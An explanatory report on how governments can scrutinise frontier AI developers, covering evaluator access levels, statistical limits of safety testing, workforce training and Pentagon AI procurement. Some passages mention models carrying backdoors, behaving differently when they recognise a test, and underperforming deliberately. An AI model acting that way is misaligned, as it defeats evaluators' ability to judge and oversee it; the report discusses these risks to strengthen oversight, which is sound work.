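# Government technical capacity to scrutinise frontier AI developers and their contractors

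## What governments must judge and what they cannot see

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ministries, armed forces and local agencies buy AI systems from these developers or from firms that build on their models. A few specialised public bodies also test whether new models are dangerous, for example whether they could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute (the UK institute), the model-testing body in the US Commerce Department (the US center) and the European Commission's AI Office. Government technical capacity is the staff, access and equipment that let officials judge a model themselves without relying on the company's claims.

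*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, lists buying AI for public use and assessing models for abilities that bear on national security among the jobs that only the federal government can do. The two jobs call for different kinds of judgement. An agency buying software to summarise benefit claims needs to know whether it does so accurately, at a fair price, and without leaking them. It can test the system on last year's claims, compare bidders, and cancel the contract if the product disappoints. An official judging danger has to consider what anybody could get out of the model, including people who work hard to defeat its safeguards (the measures a developer adds to stop misuse). The failure that matters most may never have happened before, and it could hurt people in countries whose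 governments bought nothing.

### Why the buyer knows less than the seller

Developers keep their training data secret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what companies show outside evaluators and found none that appeared to have gone beyond a minimal account covering which topics and websites the company excluded, which hazardous subjects it left in, and which areas its later training covered. An official can use such an account to guess what a model has learned, but not to tell whether the test questions were in the training data. If they were, a high score may show only that the model memorised the answers.

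The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, also stay on the developer's servers. Outsiders send questions and read the replies, and they cannot easily confirm that the model they are testing is the one the public gets.

AI products change after testing, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call configuration drift in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Even with the same weights, a developer can rewrite the standing instructions, loosen a filter, connect a new tool or route some users to a different model, and each change can alter the risk. A finding that was accurate on the day of the test may mislead within days or weeks.

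Many agencies never deal with the developer. Their AI contractor, meaning any company that supplies AI to a public body for money, may be a reseller or an integrator that builds on someone else's model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, explains that an organisation running another company's model has the logs, prompts and records of what the system did, but neither the weights nor the training data. A regulator who arrives after an accident typically has only inputs and outputs. An agency can question its integrator closely and still learn little about the model, because the integrator knows little about it too. Developers also make special versions for particular customers, sometimes with different safeguards, so a good result for the public product may not carry over to the one a ministry bought.

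### What each level of access lets an evaluator establish

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Its value depends on the evaluator's access, which ranges from the model's answers alone to its weights, training records and the company's staff. Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model itself into three levels.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can establish | What it tends to miss |
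|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning; in better arrangements, query a version without refusals or with the filters off | That a dangerous ability, or a way around the safeguards, exists | Behaviour that no prompt happened to trigger, such as a backdoor (a hidden cue that changes what the model does) |
| Grey-box | Also see the probability the model assigned to each piece of text, change how it picks its words, and train it further on the evaluator's own data | Closer estimates of how often a behaviour occurs, and of the most the model could do | Much of what happens inside the model |
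| White-box | Also read and alter the model's internal states, and test each filter separately | Whether an ability, or deliberate underperformance, lies beneath the ordinary answers | How the company uses, secures and makes decisions about the model |

Evaluators have debated how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the least an informative audit needs, partly because its results show how the real system behaves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on closed models as of January 2026, so the evidence for these methods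 came from models whose weights anyone can download. Developers also have a reason to be cautious about granting access, since an outsider can use even the probabilities available through grey-box access to work out parts of a model's design.

Short deadlines limit evaluators as much as restricted access does. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they meet their legal duties, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that broke, and that they find mostly the obvious problems.

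### What a clean test proves

Even a patient evaluator with black-box access faces a statistical limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, and any higher rate would make a run without failures even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is very close to 3/n for more than about 30 trials.

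The harm a model causes depends on how much it is used as well as how often it fails. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates a deployed model's expected failures by multiplying its failure rate by the number of queries. The figures below are for a model that answers a million requests a day.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still consistent with them | Failures a day at that rate |
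|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The right-hand column gives upper limits. The true number may be zero, but 3,000 clean trials are not enough to distinguish zero from 1,000. An evaluator can automate three million short questions, but not three million tasks that each need a biologist to grade the answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states a theorem that, for any fixed number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a result with no failures is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts.

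The failure rate in real use can also exceed the bound, because 3/n assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent of one another. Neither assumption holds for long. Attackers search for requests that work and then share them. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently in one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that if a model follows a single policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, the trials together carry no more information than that one policy does, and running more of them adds little.

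Published results often omit the number of independent trials, n, that the formula needs, and an official cannot calculate anything from a "0%" reported without it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's counted tasks scored over 30 attempts each, and Google's counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used as the number of independent trials.

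The failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. The stress-testing paper used three definitions, the narrowest counting only harmful answers and the broadest also counting gibberish and any answer that was not a refusal. Google's open model Gemma produced almost no gibberish but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. A buyer who asks for a failure rate without first settling the definition could rank the two models in either order.

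The 3/n bound also doesn't help once testing has found some failures and the concern is kinds of failure not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) shows that, without assumptions about the inputs, any bound on the probability of such failures that is fixed before testing must be 100%, because they might come in so many rare varieties that testing barely touches them. Its method recalculates the bound as results arrive and lets testing stop once it falls below a chosen threshold. The simplest version still requires inputs drawn at random from one fixed source, and an attacker's inputs will not be drawn that way.

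Deeper access helps in part, because an evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can estimate how likely a bad answer is without waiting for one to appear. This requires the developer's permission and staff who know how to use the probabilities.

### How much expertise is enough

Governments have four main methods of getting such staff:

1. Certification sets a formal standard of training and experience that an official must meet to hold a type of post. Agencies can add credentials, which are shorter specialised qualifications. This reaches thousands of buyers, though it will not turn them into researchers.
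2. Staff rotation moves people temporarily between government and industry, universities or other agencies, often by secondment, in which the person stays on the home organisation's payroll. It brings in current knowledge, and sometimes divided loyalties.
3. University partnership brings in academics, and sometimes their laboratories, without making them officials.
4. Retention means paying or recruiting outside the normal rules so that specialists come and stay. The technical allowance that the UK institute adds to civil service salaries is one example.

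Which of these a government needs depends on how much expertise it wants. Scholars of public administration have long used the idea of the "smart buyer" to describe how much an agency needs for contracting in general. In this view, an agency needs to know enough to decide what to ask for, choose between sellers, and tell whether it got what it paid for, but it does not need to be able to build what it buys. A hospital buying a scanner, for example, needs a physicist who can read the specification and recognise a bad image. The America First Policy Institute similarly argues that agencies need AI experts who know which systems to procure, how to integrate them, and what new capabilities mean for strategy.

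The opposing view is that governments need technical capacity equal, or nearly equal, to that of frontier developers because of the risks involved. A smart buyer relies on finding a product's faults through use and comparing it with a rival's product. But a dangerous ability may appear only once, and the company that wants to release the model holds the best evidence about it. If weak evaluators also fail to draw out an ability that exists, their report looks the same as a report on a safe model.

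The dispute depends on whether checking an answer is easier than producing it. Checking is easier for most purchases, because the agency can test the product on its own cases, but often not for judging whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A smart buyer would know to ask for such a statement, but confirming it would require the internal results and people able to judge the quality of the tests behind them. Parity in this sense means that evaluators match the developer at finding a model's dangerous abilities and breaking its safeguards, not at training models. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can build and keep even the expertise that auditing requires, and would leave most of the work to private auditors under public supervision.

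### Five measures of the gap

Five measures allow a comparison between public and company expertise: staff numbers, pay, access, computing power, and what the evaluators find.

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which draws on the registration statement (form S-1) that the company filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Tetley (2026) reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. No government needs to match these totals, because they include sales and operations staff. They also understate what a developer can do. Claude made more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Rai's account of the company's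 amended filing in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, and Anthropic increasingly uses the model to automate evaluations and safety audits.

The pay figures are the easiest part of the filings to misread. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, or about $322,000 per employee that quarter. About $1.1 billion of that was stock, which is an accounting cost, not cash. Teknófilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado*, which traces the figures to the amended S-1 of 2 November, adds that the average is based on headcount at the end of the quarter. Without the stock, the cost works out to roughly $460,000 a year per employee, including bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. In 2025, nearly all US federal officials could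 be paid at most $250,600, including bonuses.

In London, where the UK institute competes for the same people, OpenAI's subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025. Its accounts show £87.4 million in wages and £167.8 million in share awards, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). That is almost £800,000 per person before share awards and about £2.3 million with them. Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) notes that the largest packages go to researchers, while the office also employs sales, marketing and government-affairs staff, presumably on less. Equity does more to keep people out of government than salary alone. A specialist who joins the US government from industry generally has to sell most of any stake in private technology companies, so a higher federal salary would close only part of the gap.

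Access and computing power can each make up for some shortage of staff. A developer has white-box access to its own models, the full training record, as much time as its release schedule allows, and computing power. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, and about half falls due by 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Public evaluators need computing power for every additional trial, and the America First Policy Institute considers the US center underfunded.

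The problems evaluators find are the closest thing to a direct measure of their expertise. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK institute and the US center with finding safety problems before release that developers then fixed. Finding a flaw the developer missed is good evidence that outsiders can contribute with far fewer people than the developer has. A report that finds no problems is harder to interpret, because the model may be safe, the team may be weak, or the team may have had only a week's access.

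## Training and certifying US officials who buy and test AI

A government can gain some expertise by training the officials it already has. The United States does this by certifying officials for types of post and offering shorter credentials on particular subjects. The Pentagon has a more developed system than civilian agencies, and since January 2026 it has offered a credential on testing AI. Civilian agencies rely on a 2022 law that requires the White House budget office to provide AI training for staff who manage, test and buy systems. There is little evidence about how much either has helped. In April 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, published a study of 13 AI purchases that gives better evidence about where buyers go wrong.

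### How the Pentagon certifies its testers

The Pentagon sorts the staff who develop, buy and support its equipment into seven functional areas. Test and evaluation is the third smallest, with nearly 10,000 people, about 80% of them civilians, according to the Office of Systems Engineering and Architecture's *Test and Evaluation Workforce Report* (2025). Test and evaluation staff design and run tests of weapons, vehicles and software, and advise on whether a system is ready to produce or send into service. Engineers and architects are the largest civilian group, followed by mathematicians and statisticians. The area also employs administrators and business staff.

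Everyone in the area must meet one of two certification levels, within three years of starting a foundational post or five years of starting a practitioner post. An official can therefore test systems for years before finishing the required training, and several generations of AI model may be released and replaced in that time.

The foundational level consists of three online courses, totalling 40 hours, on how the Pentagon buys things, the basics of systems engineering and the principles of testing. The practitioner level adds five courses, totalling 133 hours. The longest is a 72-hour class, taught in person or live online, in which participants work through problems in planning a test, running it and reporting the results. The exams are not especially hard. The systems engineering course uses multiple-choice and true/false questions. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which runs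 the training and now calls itself the Warfighting Acquisition University, sets a pass mark of 80% for the 17-hour course on testing principles.

The Pentagon doesn't require a degree for test work in general, though some occupations within it may. Once certified, staff must complete 80 hours of further learning every two years. The office that oversees test work recommends courses, and staff choose among them.

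Certification is meant to give the whole workforce a shared minimum of skill. The Pentagon measures skill on a five-level scale, and the Office of Systems Engineering and Architecture says the training aims for awareness and basic skills. None of the eight course descriptions mentions AI, and a tester could pass every course and still not know why a machine-learning system that worked on last year's images might fail on this year's. The office treats credentials as the remedy for such gaps, partly because a large share of the workforce already holds its certification.

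The office judges each certification course by how many students finish it, how they rate it, how relevant they find it to their work, and whether they would recommend it to colleagues. The office can use these measures to identify a dull or outdated course, but not to tell whether people who took it went on to run better tests.

### The credential on testing AI

A Pentagon credential combines two or more courses, at an intermediate level or higher, with a final project or exam in which students must show they have mastered the skills. The university plans and designs the credential, then releases each course as it finishes it. The credential opens when the last course and the final assessment are ready. After it has been in service for a year, staff begin to check annually that it is still current.

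Developing credentials takes time. In July 2025 the test area had one in service, five under construction, one in design and ten still in planning. The one in service covers statistical methods for testing and takes 32 hours. It is relevant to AI because students learn to calculate how many trials a test needs and how to express the uncertainty in the result. An official who had taken it would know to ask how many independent trials were behind a developer's "0%" failure rate. Its main technique, though, is to vary a known set of conditions in a planned way, which suits a sensor that must work at several altitudes and temperatures better than a chatbot whose users can type anything.

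The AI credential, CTST 005, is titled "T&E of AI Fundamentals". In February 2025, the Office of Systems Engineering and Architecture's *AI-Enabled Capabilities Requiring T&E* (2025) announced a course of the same name, which probably belongs to CTST 005, although the announcement did not link the two. In December, the office's *New Credentials Deployed Under ETM Functional Area* (2025) listed two more courses under CTST 005, one on AI policies relevant to testing and the other on test planning for systems that use AI.

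Defense Acquisition Magazine's *What's New at DAU* (2026) describes two courses on testing AI. The policy course covers the federal and Pentagon rules on AI, including the special rules for autonomous weapons, and how those rules affect testing. The planning course covers how a test strategy changes when a system includes AI. Both courses start from the problem that an AI system can respond to its surroundings in too many and too complicated ways for the usual test methods.

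The credential was available by January 2026, when the office's *New Credentials Deployed Under the ETM and T&E Functional Areas* (2026) invited staff to register. The announcement gave neither the credential's length nor an enrolment target, and it was too early for a meaningful count of completions. If the credential resembles the statistical one, it takes a few working days. It is taught entirely online and is also open to civilian agencies' buyers, according to *WarU Credentials Available to the Federal Workforce*, a list kept by the Federal Acquisition Institute, which trains those buyers.

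| Training | Length | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational certification | 40 hours, three courses | Testers in foundational posts, within three years |
| Practitioner certification | 133 hours, five courses | Testers in practitioner posts, within five years |
| Further learning | 80 hours every two years | All certified testers |
| Statistical testing credential | 32 hours | Anyone eligible who chooses to |
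| AI testing credential (CTST 005) | At least two online courses and a final assessment | Anyone eligible who chooses to |
| Naval Postgraduate School AI certificate | About 360 hours over four quarters | Federal employees and contractors who choose to |

The Naval Postgraduate School's *Artificial Intelligence for Military Use Certificate*, in the last row, consists of four graduate courses with lectures, reading, homework and exams, and is roughly eleven times as long as the statistical credential. It is still only a year of part-time study, and a specialist at a frontier developer will usually have spent far longer on the subject.

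Credentials are optional, so their reach depends on whether staff know about them, and an article in the U.S. Army's *Proactive Learning* reports that many soldiers don't. Testers without the AI credential can use the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which sets out how government test teams should plan and run tests of AI components, applications and whole systems. The university also added a four-course series on applied technology, including one course on machine learning and data analytics, after Congress ordered more digital training for staff who buy software.

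The idea of AI credentials for buyers predates CTST 005 by a few years. SERC (2023), a university-affiliated research centre, presented a project for the Pentagon's chief AI office that compared the data and AI skills defence buyers need with the courses the university already had. It aimed to identify training paths from existing material, which is quicker than writing new courses but limits what the training can cover.

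Testers also have to apply their training in an organisation that wants to move faster. The December 2025 bulletin that listed the two AI courses also summarised the Pentagon's new acquisition strategy, under which staff are to accept more risk and put speed ahead of a culture of compliance. A tester trained to ask for another round of trials may find that the programme manager has been told to proceed without it.

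### Civilian buyers and the 2022 training law

Congress passed the *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022) for civilian agencies, excluding the Pentagon and the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. It covers people who manage programmes, plan and test systems, award contracts, handle logistics or estimate costs, and anyone else an agency head adds. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had a year to set up a training programme with help from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. OMB must offer the training at least once a year and update it at least every two years. The law expires in October 2032.

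The required topics are how AI works, its main technical features, its benefits to government, its risks (including discrimination and loss of privacy), ways to reduce those risks, and future trends. These are a sensible introduction for someone who has never bought AI, but they don't specifically include writing a contract for AI or testing a product before paying for it, which are the tasks these officials perform.

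The law requires OMB to provide training, but it doesn't require anyone to take it, and there is no exam. OMB must be able to measure participation and collect feedback, but the law creates no record of whether buyers learned anything. Congress did not make the training a certification requirement for purchasing posts, so agencies can only encourage officials to take it unless they set their own rules.

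GSA's version went further than the law's list, with separate tracks for buyers, for leaders and policy staff, and for technical staff. About 12,000 employees had registered by September 2024, according to Nextgov's *What federal buyers need to succeed with AI-enabled procurement*, a commentary by Timothy Cooke, who runs a company that sells AI training to federal buyers. He compares this with about 200,000 acquisition staff across the government and sees little evidence that a significant portion of them receive such training. His comparison overstates the shortfall, because some 162,000 of those staff work for the Pentagon, which the law doesn't cover. The 12,000 registrations would equal a quarter of the 48,000 acquisition staff in civilian agencies. But some registrants were probably leaders or technical staff, and some presumably didn't finish, so the share of civilian buyers trained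 by then was probably lower.

A bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* (2025), would extend the programme to managers, supervisors, and data and technology staff. It would make GSA the lead agency in place of OMB and allow GSA to fold the material into other courses. The syllabus would become more practical, covering the role of data in AI and what agencies should consider when they develop, deploy and manage AI. Representative Nancy Mace reintroduced the bill in June 2025 (FedScoop, 2025), and it was still in committee a year later, according to the tracking site BillTrack50's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* (2025). The bill wouldn't add an exam or make attendance compulsory either.

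Contracting officers who buy technology can also take the Digital IT Acquisition Professional programme (DITAP), which predates today's AI models. It teaches them to buy digital services by describing the result the government wants, paying for work in short cycles, and judging vendors on what they can demonstrate. This suits the way agencies buy AI. GAO found that most of the contracts it examined were for services rather than finished products, because a model needs checking for as long as it is in use. A buyer trained through DITAP would know how to structure such a contract, but not necessarily which errors to look for in a model.

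Other civilian courses are about using AI. In July 2026 the Federal Acquisition Institute's catalogue included its *CFEN 001 AI Prompt Engineering Credential* (2026), which is two commercial online courses on writing instructions for chatbots. Staff who use a chatbot daily will get a sense of the mistakes it makes, which is some help when their agency chooses one, but it won't prepare them to compare two vendors' accuracy figures.

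Britain has tried a broader scheme. In October 2025 the Government Digital Service, which sets technology standards for British departments, launched an annual campaign to help civil servants gain technology qualifications recognised by industry. Its stated aim is to build skills inside government and reduce reliance on contractors. The campaign drew 10,000 learners and produced 1,132 certifications in its first three months, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), which summarises a letter that the head of Britain's technology department sent to Parliament in May. That is about one certification for every nine learners, though some learners may have finished later.

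The British figures are more informative than the American ones because they separate people who signed up from people who earned something. They don't show how many of the 1,132 studied AI, since the scheme also covers cloud computing, cyber security, data and software engineering. Its certifications are closer to American credentials, since nobody needs one to hold a purchasing post. The current round runs until 31 December 2026 and offers over 250 courses and qualifications. The Government Digital Service's *Get Tech Certified* (2026) lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the providers. These companies also sell to the British government, and while their courses can teach officials to run a product well, they are poorly suited to teaching them what to doubt about it.

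### What auditors found in 13 purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) shows the problems training would need to solve. Between October 2024 and April 2026, GAO examined 13 purchases in depth: four each at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. It also read 44 contracts and agreements those agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed officials there and at the Commerce Department.

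GAO chose the 13 purchases to cover different kinds of AI, types of contract and stages of development, so its findings can't be generalised to all federal purchases. It picked Homeland Security and the Pentagon partly because their AI buying was relatively mature. Agencies with less experience are unlikely to have found buying AI easier, though the audit doesn't prove that.

The audit also did not measure the effect of certification. GAO did not compare teams with and without certified staff, and the Pentagon's AI credential opened almost a year after the last contract in the sample. To show an effect, a study would need to compare similar purchases by teams with and without trained members, and check whether the trained teams wrote better test terms or caught more faults before paying. Counting credentials would not be enough, because offices that send staff on courses may be better run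 to begin with.

All five agencies told GAO that they lacked access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. They were unanimous partly because of GAO's method. GAO kept the problems that most of the agencies had mentioned and then confirmed that all five had them, so all six problems on its final list apply to every agency. At Veterans Affairs, officials buying a system to help process benefit claims struggled to write the criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise. At Homeland Security, a team buying software to spot unusual activity on computer networks had trouble getting data scientists and cyber security specialists, and fell behind on the purchase.

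Maven, a Pentagon programme now run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, uses AI to pick out possible targets in images for people to assess. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials then couldn't hold vendors to the weekly deliveries the work depended on, since the contracts didn't specify them clearly. They have been adding measures of model performance to the requirements before awarding the next round of contracts.

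In other cases, the buyers knew what they wanted but used a contract that didn't provide it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought AI to help communities draft plans for reducing damage from disasters. It used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, but the existing contract didn't let it require the vendor to keep testing the product after the award. FEMA also bought software that assesses storm damage from aerial photographs, but later found it hadn't obtained the rights to share the results with state and federal partners. GSA acquired a chatbot it hadn't requested, as an add-on to a system for tracking building maintenance. GAO warns that agencies that accept AI this way, without terms written for it, risk unexpected costs and models that become less reliable over time.

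Some buyers got into difficulty for reasons other than a lack of technical knowledge, and the Army avoided one such problem by working out the total cost of a purchase. Vendors offered it targeting software for a new combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million a year for licences alone. The Army rejected the offer and is looking for a cheaper arrangement. An official can work out the cost for a whole fleet before signing without knowing how a neural network works.

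Agencies' failure to record what officials learn about AI systems may be the cheapest problem to fix. In January 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned a system for finding signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Officials didn't write down what they had learned, although the department had several other AI purchases under way for the same purpose. FEMA staff noticed that the agency's damage assessment software confused different types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those it was trained on. They told the vendor but didn't record these concerns, and FEMA renewed the contract for another year. The agency had retired the system by February 2026.

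None of the four agencies GAO reviewed had policies requiring staff to record lessons from buying AI, even though OMB had told agencies in April 2025 to share what they learned through a common online library run by GSA. Officials told GAO that they had each had to work out how to buy AI on their own. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons, and Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026. A course for buyers is much more useful if students can study a real contract, see where it failed and rewrite it, but the agencies were not collecting the material for such exercises.

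### The teams that did better

GAO singled out two programmes for the steps they took against these problems. One is Maven, whose officials, after a poor start, built up teams of computer scientists, software engineers, testers, cyber security experts and product managers to advise on decisions from the first contract to the last. They gave small contracts to several AI vendors and tested the results before committing to larger ones. They also studied costs over several years to estimate the cost of maintaining the system as well as buying it.

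USAi is a General Services Administration (GSA) platform that lets agencies use chat models from several companies. GSA's chief officers for AI, privacy and cyber security worked together so that the USAi team could reach specialists in each field. The team repeatedly runs the leading models through a set of tests to see how performance changes and whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. It plans to do this before awarding multi-year contracts. GSA also negotiated to pay for use instead of buying a licence for every employee, since it doesn't expect most of them to use the service heavily.

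GAO relied on officials' accounts and did not check whether the two programmes ended up with better or cheaper AI. The programmes are still useful models because each drew on a team's combined expertise, so the contracting officer didn't have to understand the tests in detail and the computer scientist didn't have to know procurement law. OMB's guidance asks agencies to assemble such teams for AI purchases, but agencies without data scientists will lack that expertise on their teams.

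Teams of this kind still benefit from training. Maven's officials held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff on who should own data and intellectual property, and afterwards said they still needed more training on the contract clauses. The university offers an online credential in intellectual property that suits a gap of about this size.

### What a short credential can and cannot teach

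Most of the failures GAO described happened because officials didn't ask the necessary questions or contracts lacked the necessary terms, and officials can learn both in a few days. They can learn to ask a vendor how many independent trials a result is based on, what counted as a failure, which version of the model was tested, and whether the model could have been trained on the test data. They can also learn to require a test before the award and to write contracts that let the agency repeat the test when the vendor updates the model, tie payment to measured performance, and state clearly who owns the data. OMB already recommends that agencies run independent tests on data that the vendor can't see and that resembles what the system will encounter in use.

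Suppose an agency is buying software to summarise benefit claims and can tolerate a serious error in at most one claim in 500. By the 3/n rule, which applies when a test finds no errors, the software would have to handle about 1,500 past claims, chosen at random and kept from the vendor, without a serious error. The agency must first define a serious error, and a contracting officer with a short credential could write the test into the contract. Someone who knows the benefit rules must read the summaries, which staff who process claims every day could do. Training like this would have helped at Maven in its early days, and at FEMA when it was weighing whether a quicker contract was worth the loss of testing.

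Running someone else's test is a little harder. USAi's staff do it routinely, and a tester with the Pentagon's AI and statistical credentials could probably do it if they could call on a specialist. But a test still produces a score when its software is faulty or its questions were in the model's training data. A beginner may not notice the problem, and a certificate may make colleagues less likely to question the result.

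To design a new evaluation of a frontier model, the evaluator has to decide which harm is in question and which ability would make it more likely, then devise tasks that measure that ability without simply asking for the dangerous information. Experts in biology or cyber security have to try the tasks and grade the answers. Someone also has to get the model to perform at its best, perhaps by giving it tools or training it further. Specialists with years of practice find this difficult to do within three weeks, as Charnock and colleagues reported.

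The Pentagon's AI credential was designed for systems that use AI for a military purpose, which testers can check against a set requirement. It was not designed for general-purpose models, which are not limited to one use. The Pentagon now buys those too, and in July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. Courses also have no agreed testing procedure to teach. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told the Government Accountability Office that well-defined universal tests for AI do not yet exist because the services are too varied and complex.

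## The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI developers

The Pentagon used frontier models through other companies before it signed large agreements with the developers. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, without committing to spend the full amount (CDAO, 2025). The office wanted "agentic" AI, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. An earlier task force had studied generative AI for almost 18 months before endorsing it as an area for investment (Breaking Defense, 2025). Within eight months of the awards the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic, and the lawsuits that followed revealed unusual detail about how the Pentagon checks the models it buys.

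### What the agreements let the Pentagon ask for

The Pentagon made the awards through other transaction agreements, which Congress lets it use for research and prototypes outside most procurement rules. Regulations supply ordinary defence contracts with standard clauses on inspection, cost audits and the government's rights in data and software. The two sides of an other transaction agreement negotiate nearly all of these terms themselves. Companies that dislike the standard clauses are more willing to sign such agreements, but the government may get no right to information that its negotiators failed to request.

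The law still generally requires a prototype agreement worth more than $5 million to let GAO examine the company's records, though Congress exempts companies that have given the government no audit access under another agreement in the previous year. Auditors could use the clause to see how a developer spent the money, but it would not entitle the Pentagon to the model's weights or training data.

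An ordinary contract would probably not have provided those either, because the Pentagon usually takes commercial software under the licence the seller offers other customers. Negotiating from scratch could produce a better result, since officials could ask for the developer's own test results, notice before a version changes, or time with the model before its release. But they would need to know that these things exist and matter, and GAO's audit of 13 AI purchases found buyers who had overlooked much simpler terms.

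Much of the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's model, came through other companies' contracts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used it since November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, a March 2026 court decision. Platform partners like Palantir agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so the Pentagon used Claude under terms its contractor had accepted.

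### Thirty days to deploy a new model

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a much faster pace in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He told the CDAO to arrange deliveries so the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a primary criterion in procurement.

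The obstacle is security authorisation, the formal decision that software may run on a given network. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, reports that this routinely takes the Army, Navy and Air Force three to six months or longer. The Army has an extra difficulty because each setting needs its own assessment, so approval for its office network does not cover a device in the field.

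Hegseth's remedy was a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also gave the CDAO authority to speed up reciprocity, under which one part of the department accepts another's authorisation. Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles case by case after they arise, and proposes a standing certification route that all the services would accept.

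An evaluation lasting the EU code's 20 working days would take up nearly all of the 30 calendar days, unless the developer handed over the model early. Security staff would have to work at the same time. Hegseth accepted some of this risk, writing that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment".

In September 2026, officials were still waiting for much of what the order promised. Vincent (2026) interviewed users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for staff, for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The platform had only recently received military-tuned versions of frontier models. One official said they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let other software access the models. The same restriction would prevent testers from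 running thousands of automated trials, although the Pentagon's testers may have better access than ordinary staff.

### Who tests the models

In 2024 the Pentagon's operational testing office, which judges whether equipment works in realistic conditions, issued a manual on testing AI. The manual requires government test data to be independent of the data the contractor trained on. If a contractor has trained a system on a known set of labelled images, testers can choose different ones. With a frontier model, whose training data is secret, testers can be confident that test data is independent only if it has never been public. The Pentagon is better placed than most buyers to meet this requirement, because a developer is unlikely to have trained on its classified reports.

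Someone still has to turn those reports into tests. Courtney notes that the services label and store data differently, so testers may have to reformat another service's data before they can use it. Each service also sets its own standard for sufficient evidence, including sample sizes and which attacks to simulate. If the Air Force certified a model for predicting faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results.

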